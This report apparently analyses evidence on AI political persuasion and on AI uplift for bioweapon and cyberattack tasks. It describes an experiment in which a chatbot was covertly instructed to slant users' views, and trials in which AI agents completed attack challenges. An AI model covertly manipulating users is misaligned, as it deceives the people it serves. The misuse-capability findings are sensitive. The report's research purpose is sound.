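Another test supports the explanation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted chatbot could persuade people on this platform when they discussed the relevant subject with it at some length.

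An analyst who used the open conversation to predict the covert campaign's effect would have been wrong by a factor of ten, even though only the way of using the chatbot differed, not the people or the issue. The zero effect found in campaign research would have been a closer prediction, but the reasons for the two results differed. Voters received the campaigns' messages and stuck with their party, whereas the covert chatbot often delivered no message. The two figures could therefore diverge if people began to discuss politics with chatbots more often.

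A company could also make its chatbot push harder, but users might notice. Even though the chatbot's instructions were restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to see it as biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. The researchers changed only those instructions, though, and a company might get a stronger effect by training the model itself to persuade or by having it draw on slanted sources. The researchers also expect covert persuasion to be weaker on an issue that already divides the parties, but they accept that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

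### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Advertisers used AI far more in the November 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by May and at least 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the count had reached 220 by October. The project regards its totals as undercounts because it found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring.

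The $187 million that Deck reports is the later total, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is a large sum for a new technique, but it is less than 3% of all advertising for the election cycle, which the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put above $7 billion by late October.

Campaigns did not consistently disclose their use of AI in ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reported that 48% of the ads in the project's count carried an AI disclaimer in May. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer by October. At least 29 states had laws banning or restricting AI in campaign ads, but the federal government did not require labels.

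Labels may not have weakened the ads. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinions by almost 10 points. Telling people that AI had written a message did not change how persuasive it was, although most of them believed the label. A label may have more effect on a fake video of a candidate, because it warns viewers that the event never happened.

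The spending, the missing labels and the election results don't measure the ads' effect on votes. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. PolitiFact describes a lifelike ad in which he appears to proclaim that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". He won, but he might have won by more without the fakes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists were still learning how to use such ads after heavy losses across the country, but those losses had many possible causes. To estimate the ads' effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them, ideally by random assignment.

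Until someone does that, the older research on advertising is probably a better starting point than the chatbot experiments, because an AI-generated video is still a short, one-way message that people see while doing something else. Deceptive videos may differ from ordinary ads because they invent what a candidate said, which the older experiments do not cover well.

People also worried about outcomes other than votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March 2026 Marist survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) reported experts' concern that voters would also start to doubt genuine material. Both could happen without changing who won, so an election result cannot show whether those warnings were right.

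### Which differences mattered

Persuasion seems to depend most on whether people pay attention to an argument at all. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion guarantee that people receive the message, a limitation that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call "enforced exposure". In ordinary use, people rarely receive such messages. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

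A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. Suppose an open conversation with an AI shifts opinion by 13 points at first and by 1.9 points ten months later, as in the UK experiments. If 2% of voters have such a conversation ten months before an election, average opinion on election day will shift by 0.04 points. If half of voters do, it will shift by almost one point. Doubling the AI's skill would matter much less than this 25-fold difference in reach.

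People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than average, and their opinions tend to be harder to change. Experiments with paid participants include many people who would never have started such a conversation, so they could overstate both how many people would start one and how much it would persuade them.

The results for the slowed-down AI and the brief covert remarks both suggest that, once a conversation has begun, its length and the amount of evidence in it matter a great deal. This may be why older findings about AI also became poor predictors of how well it persuades. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven recent models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads, whereas earlier research had found no such advantage.

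The evidence for tailoring is weaker. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion and found that fitting the message to the person, or letting the person interact with the AI, was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. The covert chatbot persuaded few users even though it could draw on their stated preferences. A looser kind of tailoring may help in long conversations, because an AI that makes 37 claims is more likely than a human who makes a handful to mention one that matters to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible but cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation that every claim adds a little.

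Campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, which falls between the cases researchers have studied. The AI argues openly and at length, but voters can ignore the message, and many already favor a party. Neither the zero effect from canvassing nor the 13-point effect from paid conversations is a safe estimate for this use. Campaigns could measure the effect by texting a random sample of voters and later asking everyone, including those who never replied, how they voted.

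## Does evidence on AI and bioweapons tell us about AI and cyberattacks?

Evidence from laboratory biology has been a poor guide to how much AI helps with cyberattacks. In the first half of 2026, researchers published a large trial in each domain, and neither found clear evidence that access to AI helped people finish a long, difficult task. At that point, an analyst could have correctly predicted the cyber result from the biology result. But four weeks after the cyber trial appeared, members of the same team reported that newer AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves instead of only giving advice, had solved every challenge in it. The laboratory evidence has changed less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review from September, still found that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that physical skill remains a substantial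 barrier.

### What the trials tested

In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, only 9 of 153 participants completed the core tasks, too few to show whether language models helped. The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone, four hours a day, on five harmless tasks that stood in for producing a virus. The models they used had no safety filters.

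Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. They later combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit. The effect on partial progress was more consistent, with a larger share of the AI group getting through at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

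AI made a much bigger difference when the biology tasks were done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and programming problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

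The study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy itself was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so much of the result depends on how those ten used the models.

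RAND, an American research organisation, ran the cyber trial for the UK's AI Security Institute and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to leading chatbots and set everyone three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges on practice systems. AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a full chain, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds.

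In the retest reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stalled.

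| Test | Who did the work | Result without AI | Result with AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology, 2025 models | 153 novices, eight weeks | 6.6% completed the core tasks | 5.2% completed them | 1.42-fold for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Computer-based biology, 2025 models | 57 novices, up to 13 hours a task | About 5% accuracy | Over 17% accuracy | Odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
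| Cyber challenges, 2025 chatbots | 157 novices and technical users | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | On the easiest chain, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical users |
| The same cyber challenges, 2026 agents | AI agents, lightly supervised | No comparison group | All solved, in under an hour each | Not estimated |

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study, and the table shows why. One trial counted people who finished a sequence of tasks, and another counted correct answers. Participants' access to AI also differed. Half of the RAND participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. In the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, and the laboratory trial used models without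 filters. RAND's first trial may therefore understate what an attacker with an unrestricted chatbot could have done in 2025.

### Why the two null results meant different things

Suppose a task has two steps, working out what to do and then doing it, and people must succeed at both. Suppose also that AI raises the success rate at the first step from 40% to 80%. If the second step is physical and its success rate stays at 5%, overall success rises from 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% to 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%.

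A trial the size of the laboratory one would probably miss that change, even though AI had doubled people's chance of completing the knowledge step. With 77 people in each group, we would expect one or two successes without AI and three with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant effect.

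Now suppose the second step is digital. A chatbot that only gives advice might leave the success rate of that step at 5%, so overall success would again rise from 2% to 4%. But if a later system can perform the step itself and succeeds half the time, overall success reaches 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That is ten times the rate with the chatbot, even though the AI is no better at the knowledge step.

In both versions, the second step is the bottleneck that limits how often the whole chain succeeds. A null result from either trial would be correct at the time of publication. But a software update can remove the digital bottleneck, so the cyber result could become outdated much sooner.

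RAND's two studies fit this pattern. In the first, participants had to turn a chatbot's advice into commands, read the output and decide what to try next. Claude Code does all of that itself. The retest used the same challenges, so the improvement didn't come from easier ones. But it used both newer models and a different way of running them, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had no human participants, and a novice would still have to install the agent and want to use it.

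In the laboratory, participants had to do the work by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show technique better than text does. Over the eight weeks, the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had the same difficulty. During the design stage, a chatbot often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. In the final version, which used a different model, three of five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of five without it. Ten participants are too few to show whether AI caused the difference.

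The laboratory trial also included a computer-based design stage in one task, and the models frequently gave wrong answers there, so physical skill does not fully explain the trial's result. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so this result may be partly out of date too. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that researchers have overstated the barrier of hands-on knowledge, and they describe experimental systems in which AI directs robots through routine laboratory procedures. If people without training could use such systems, the second step in biology would start to resemble the digital one. Until someone repeats the trial with current models, its 1.42 is an estimate for beginners using mid-2025 chatbots.

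The computer-based biology study suggests that the type of step matters more than the harm domain. Although it concerned biology, its results resemble those of RAND's retest more than those of the laboratory trial. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI, so the novices seem to have limited the models' performance. On one problem, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for information, which is where AI could have helped most.

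Even for work done entirely on a computer, an old result may not apply to a new model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists the published trials. One 2024 trial with 15 teams found no significant uplift from language models. A later one reported results 1.70 times as good with one Claude model and 2.53 times as good with another.

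A result from one cyber test may also not hold in another. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 people by experience, randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, and let everyone explore a practice network for eight hours. People with the agent found more genuine weaknesses and reached more of the network. But when the same agent ran alone for the same time, it did not gain a foothold on any internal computer.

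RAND's agents had succeeded alone, but they used different models and faced challenges with a defined goal. In an open-ended test, someone has to choose what to pursue and judge whether it worked. An analyst who used the RAND retest to predict the agent's performance alone on this network would have been wrong, even though both tested AI in cyberattacks.

### Feedback, repetition and worst-case damage

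People attacking a computer system usually learn within seconds whether a step worked, and an AI agent can use that information immediately. In a laboratory, it can take days to learn whether a step worked, and the cause of a failure may not be visible. Participants in the laboratory trial could attempt each task as many times as they liked, but the eight-week duration limited how many attempts they could make.

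An attacker who can try many times may succeed even if each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, someone who makes five attempts has a 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 100 has a 98% chance. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful if all 100 target systems have the same protection. Still, a success rate that would be reassuring for a slow and expensive laboratory project could be alarming for software that costs little to run again.

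The worst outcomes are more severe for bioweapons than for cyberattacks. A cyberattack can endanger lives if it disables a hospital, but the owners can often disconnect and rebuild the affected computers. Nobody can recall a pathogen that is spreading between people, so small increases in probability matter more in biology. For example, doubling a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an event that kills a million people adds 100 expected deaths a year. No trial could detect such a change directly. A statistically insignificant result is therefore a weaker reason to do nothing about biological risk than about a minor kind of computer crime.

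Defenders also have different options. A software company that learns of a flaw can often write a correction, called a patch, within weeks and send it to users automatically, but there is no comparable way to update people's immune systems. Biology has other controls, such as the screening that companies making DNA to order can do on their orders, although Chan and colleagues warn that AI-assisted design is putting such screening under strain.

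Software patches have limits too, because they protect only the systems whose owners install them. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports official advice to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. In RAND's retest, one AI model saved time by building on the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack, which suggests that an incomplete repair after one intrusion could make the next one faster.

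### Disclosure norms from software security

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and the public later. People on both sides of an early dispute about AI drew on this practice. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two students rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that delays in publishing software flaws often last only about a month.

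Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether the comparison is sound. They accept that publishing a software flaw often improves security. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, which they call "counterfactual possession", and defenders can usually create and easily distribute a patch that fully removes the problem. If these conditions hold, publication helps defenders much more than attackers.

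The conditions often don't hold elsewhere. Research on how to make a virus may not help anyone protect against it, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Flaws in locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in master-key systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the systems, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

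AI misuse can be even harder to patch when it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be fixed with an update. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag genuine speakers. Attackers can also train their systems to evade it.

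Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so their conclusion doesn't show that AI research should be secret. It also doesn't support secrecy throughout biology, because Shevlane and Dafoe think publication might help defenders more where researchers could develop a treatment reasonably quickly. Hong and colleagues took a middle course with their trial by asking an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks before they published.

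The paper also explains that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. AI agents probably widen that zone. Unskilled attackers used to need someone else to write code that exploited a known flaw, but Sperisen and colleagues found that Claude Code could write and run such code on request. Publishing a flaw may therefore help more attackers now than it did in 2020. But AI also makes attackers more likely to find the flaw without the publication, which is a reason to tell defenders quickly. The norm may therefore need new evidence even in software security, where it originated.

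### The attacks of autumn 2026

For much of 2026, AI's growing ability to attack computer systems did not produce a visible rise in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of known flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

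Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements may have been based on different measures, but organisations also take time to detect and report attacks. An analyst who treated the early lack of reports as evidence that AI was not helping attackers would have been misled.

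The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that specialists originally designed for authorised security testing. They combined these tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The NCSC said the tools searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale. But it found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and it judged that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

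So older evidence remained accurate about defence, but not about what unskilled people could do with AI. This is probably because a defence such as a patch removes the weakness itself, so neither a human attacker nor an AI agent can exploit it. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals.

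Faster attacks can still make an adequate defence inadequate. Suppose an organisation installs patches within 30 days and attackers used to need 60 days to reach its systems. If AI cuts that to one day, the same routine leaves the organisation exposed for 29 days. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that AI can find in minutes. Its finding also covers only what good practice could prevent and doesn't measure how many organisations follow it. The attacks it saw were easy to detect, so its evidence may not include stealthier ones.

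A test result from December 2026 raises a further doubt. The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds practice networks called cyber ranges, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest one even though it contained no planted flaw. This ability had been growing for some time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one 32 steps long. Performance improved as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

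If attackers' tools begin to find flaws that nobody else knows about, patching known flaws will no longer stop nearly all attacks. The NCSC responded to the December result by telling organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. Both measures are familiar, and connecting fewer systems also works against unknown flaws because attackers cannot easily reach an offline system. But the finding about the autumn attacks applies to the tools used that autumn, so analysts will need to check it again as attackers adopt stronger models.

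### Whether novices gain most

Many discussions of misuse assume that AI helps novices most, because experts already know what it can teach them. RAND's first trial partly supports this. On the easiest chain, novices gained 18 points and technical users gained 5. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical users, though these differences were not statistically significant. The uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and AI seems to have given people enough skill or motivation to get started. In the laboratory trial, people with AI were also more likely to begin tasks, so this finding did hold in both domains.

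A competition run by Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, had more mixed results. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days in November 2025. Across all teams, those with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was only 1.69, so by this measure AI helped weaker teams more. But the difference in speed was larger among the top 5%, where AI teams were 4.1 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times overall. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

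Part of the contradiction comes from how the company measured success. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so AI could not have raised its score. A team that already solves 60% of challenges can improve by a factor of 1.67 at most, while a team that solves 5% could improve twentyfold, so ratios tend to show larger gains for beginners. Using ratios instead of percentage points also changes where the AI teams' advantage looks larger in the company's figures. On "very easy" challenges, AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6% and human teams 19.1%, and on "easy" ones the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The ratio is larger for the easy challenges (3.4 against 2.2), but the gap is larger for the very easy ones (23.5 points against 14.2).

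The speed figures have a different problem because they include only teams that solved the challenge. Suppose that without AI, only the best of the weaker teams can solve a challenge, and they take two hours. With AI, less able teams solve it too, but they take four hours. The typical time will then be longer for teams with AI, even if AI slowed nobody down. The loops suggest that some beginners did lose time, but the 12.5% could overstate how many.

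Teams also chose whether to use AI, and the company ranked them by results that AI had affected. The top 5% of AI teams was only six teams, some of which might have ranked much lower without AI. The competition is therefore good evidence that skilled teams can work very fast with AI, but weaker evidence about how much AI added at each skill level. RAND assigned AI access at random, so its comparison is more trustworthy, though its difference between 18 and 5 points was also uncertain.

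Among experienced people in the trial by Yu and colleagues, AI improved results overall, but the highest individual score came from someone working without it. One person's score is weak evidence about the average effect, but it shows that AI had not made expertise redundant. People with AI also tested many more systems they had no permission to test, so some of the activity AI added was against their instructions.

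In biology, people with intermediate expertise may gain the most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some university training could benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect, but the researchers could test this on only one task. Almost all participants were beginners, so the trial could not compare beginners with trained biologists.

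RAND's 18- and 5-point results are therefore a poor basis for estimating who could misuse biology. They come from the easiest of three computer tasks, which took no manual skill to complete, and from chatbots that newer ones outperformed in RAND's retest within a year. To make that estimate, an analyst would need a trial that gives the same laboratory task to people at several levels of training.

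## What happens when risk models fill gaps with figures from other fields?

Nobody has run a trial to measure how many people could make a dangerous virus with and without AI, so anyone who models the risk of bioterrorism has to estimate those numbers. Righetti (2025) tried to do this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. He relied on expert opinion and records of terrorism where he could, and also drew on fields as distant as surgery and dieting.

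### Six factors and a headline figure

The model covers one scenario, in which up to five people acting on their own deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti estimates six factors and multiplies them together for each of three groups: people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called science graduates below), and everyone else with enough money to try. An arrow in the table shows how a figure changes if AI passes two thresholds.

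| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
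| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

For the PhDs, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 gives about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of an attack is about 0.6% a year. The other two groups raise that chance to 0.8%. A fifth of attacks become epidemics, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% a year.

Righetti let every factor vary in simulations and reached almost the same answer, 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the probability would rise to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

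AI would cross the first threshold if a trial found that it enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It would cross the second if expert judges rated graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Crossing the second threshold doesn't change the table, because Righetti assumes that better planning would roughly offset the lower ability of the people who could now reach that stage.

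The remaining changes are his own assumptions, such as that more people would attempt an attack once they thought they could succeed. If willingness stayed at its baseline, the table's figures would give an epidemic probability of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motives that no laboratory trial can test.

### Surgical errors and laboratory steps

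Experts disagree widely about how many people could make a virus in a laboratory. One published assessment that Righetti found put the chance at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. A survey of experts and forecasters implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. He settled on 1% and 20%, and compared these estimates with error rates in other technical work as a "sanity check".

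Righetti's first comparison is with surgery. A study of 9,830 operations found complications in 3.4% of them, and medical error played a part in 78.3% of those. That gives an error rate of 2.7% per operation, which he rounds to 3%. He counts 14 hard steps in a laboratory protocol for influenza. If each step goes wrong 3% of the time, the chance of completing all 14 is 0.97¹⁴, or 65%.

This calculation applies a rate for whole operations to single steps. An operation also has many steps, so an analyst could just as well compare it with the whole protocol, which would put the protocol's success rate at 97%. An analyst cannot tell from the surgical data which comparison is right. Righetti treats 65% as an upper limit because he presumes the laboratory work is harder than surgery.

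The figure for science graduates comes from a different source, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which lists error rates for generic tasks. It gives 2% for routine work by practised people, and Righetti multiplies this by four for people without experience. If the protocol has 100 routine actions and each goes wrong 8% of the time, the chance of completing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. His own estimate of 1% is more than 40 times as high.

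Righetti made four other comparisons for science graduates. The technique's rate for complex tasks gives a success rate of less than one in a million. Studies of people using an ultrasound scanner for the first time, students handling a pipette and inexperienced glider pilots give 20%, 78% and 85%, respectively. He treats the first figure as a lower limit and the other three as upper limits, so any rate from almost zero to 20% is consistent with the comparisons. His 1% is within that range, but so are 0.01% and 15%.

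Righetti acknowledges that these comparisons have an "obvious external validity issue" and calls the 0.02% figure highly uncertain. He was probably right not to move his estimate towards it. But almost any plausible estimate would have passed this check, so it adds little confidence in the one he chose.

### Terrorists, thieves and gym members

Righetti also uses the generic error rates to estimate how many people would overcome real-world obstacles, and here they are an input to the model. He treats the obstacles as four independent steps and gives each the technique's highest failure rate, about 30%. The chance of passing all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

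Success rates vary widely across records of crime and terrorism. Individuals who tried to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded in 26% of recorded cases. Of 32 plots to kill American presidents since the Second World War, two, or 6%, killed or injured the target. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18, or 78%, succeeded. These cases differ greatly in how well the target was guarded and how likely a failed attempt was to be recorded.

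Righetti uses this evidence to estimate about 20% for novices in general. He then reasonably raises the estimate, because anyone who had already succeeded in the laboratory would probably be unusually capable. His report gives the new figure as 50% in the text, 26% in the results tables and 33% in the summary. The 26% and 33% might be different averages of the same uncertain range, but using 50% in the calculation above would raise the probability of an epidemic with AI from 1.1% to about 2.0%.

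Righetti uses the presidential plots again as a guide to how many people might try. His main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year), or about 0.1 per million. His appendix gives one plot per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix appears to be correct, since an average of 175 million adults over more than seven decades comes to about 13 billion person-years, and 32 plots over that total is about one per 400 million.

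His final estimate for science graduates is 0.03 per million, between the main text's 0.1 and the 0.01 he derives from past attempts with unconventional weapons. If he had used the appendix's figure instead of 0.1, both comparison figures would be below his estimate. He also allows for plots that never became public, so 0.03 may still be defensible, but the slip shows how easily a rate can change when an analyst applies it to a different population.

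Someone who works on a virus for a year is more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after three months, so Righetti estimated how quickly people give up. Using forecasts and records of terrorist plots, mostly bombings and shootings, he concluded that about half drop out each time the length of the effort doubles. By that estimate, 32% of those who work for one month would continue to three months and 16% to six. He used dieting and gym attendance only to check this estimate.

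In a dieting study, 71% of participants were still taking part after three months and 44% after six. Righetti treats these figures as upper limits for terrorists, who work under harder conditions, and he also calls this comparison a sanity check. Removing the comparisons with dieters, gym members and surgeons would not change his headline figure. That figure is partly based on the records of conventional terrorism and the 30% failure rate, so flaws in those matter more.

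### How errors multiply along a chain

A small mistake in a borrowed rate grows when an analyst applies the rate to many steps. If the error rate per step is 6% instead of 3%, the chance of completing 14 steps falls from 65% to 42%. At 16%, the rate the generic technique gives for complex tasks, the chance falls to 9%.

The six factors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates each by a factor of two gets a result 2⁶, or 64, times too high. If each estimate is equally likely to be twice or half the true value, the errors partly cancel, but the result is still typically off by a factor of about 5.5. When 11 experts and forecasters reviewed Righetti's model, their ranges widened along the chain, from about tenfold for the number of people to about a thousandfold for expected deaths.

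Multiplying the rates also assumes that success at one step doesn't change the odds of success at the next. Righetti points out that this is wrong even for his surgeons, because a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average and so more likely to succeed at the eleventh.

Multiplying average success rates across steps can greatly underestimate a group's overall success rate when some members are much more capable than others. Suppose a task has 14 steps, and half of a group succeeds at each step 99% of the time while the other half succeeds 50% of the time. The average success rate per step is 74.5%, which gives an estimate of 0.745¹⁴, or 1.6%, for the whole task. But 87% of the capable half would complete all 14 steps and almost none of the others would, so the group's true success rate is 43%. An analyst who knew the average rate for every step exactly would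 still underestimate the group's success rate by a factor of 27.

The reviewers' median estimates were close to Righetti's, with a 0.1% annual probability of an epidemic, rising to 0.6% with AI. However, they had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. A stronger test would compare predictions with results that nobody had yet seen.

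### What forecasters expected from the biology trial

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a test of this kind before the results of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues were known. It asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how many beginners would complete the three core tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts.

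| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no increase. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions. Much of their error came from overestimating beginners rather than AI. They expected more than four times as many people to succeed without AI as did. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques were to learn.

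None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so this one trial doesn't prove that generalists predict such results better. But it is a reason for caution about expert judgement, which bioterrorism models use where records are lacking. If experts can be so wrong about three laboratory tasks, their estimates of a whole attack should have wide margins of error.

The trial doesn't directly test the 1% or the 11% in Righetti's table. He wanted to know how many science graduates could make a complete influenza virus if they kept working for as long as they were willing. The trial measured how many beginners, mostly undergraduates, finished three component tasks in eight weeks, so the 6.6% who succeeded without AI don't show that his 1% is too low. The organisers also supplied the materials, so the trial provides no evidence about real-world obstacles, and it cannot show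 how many people would want to cause an epidemic.

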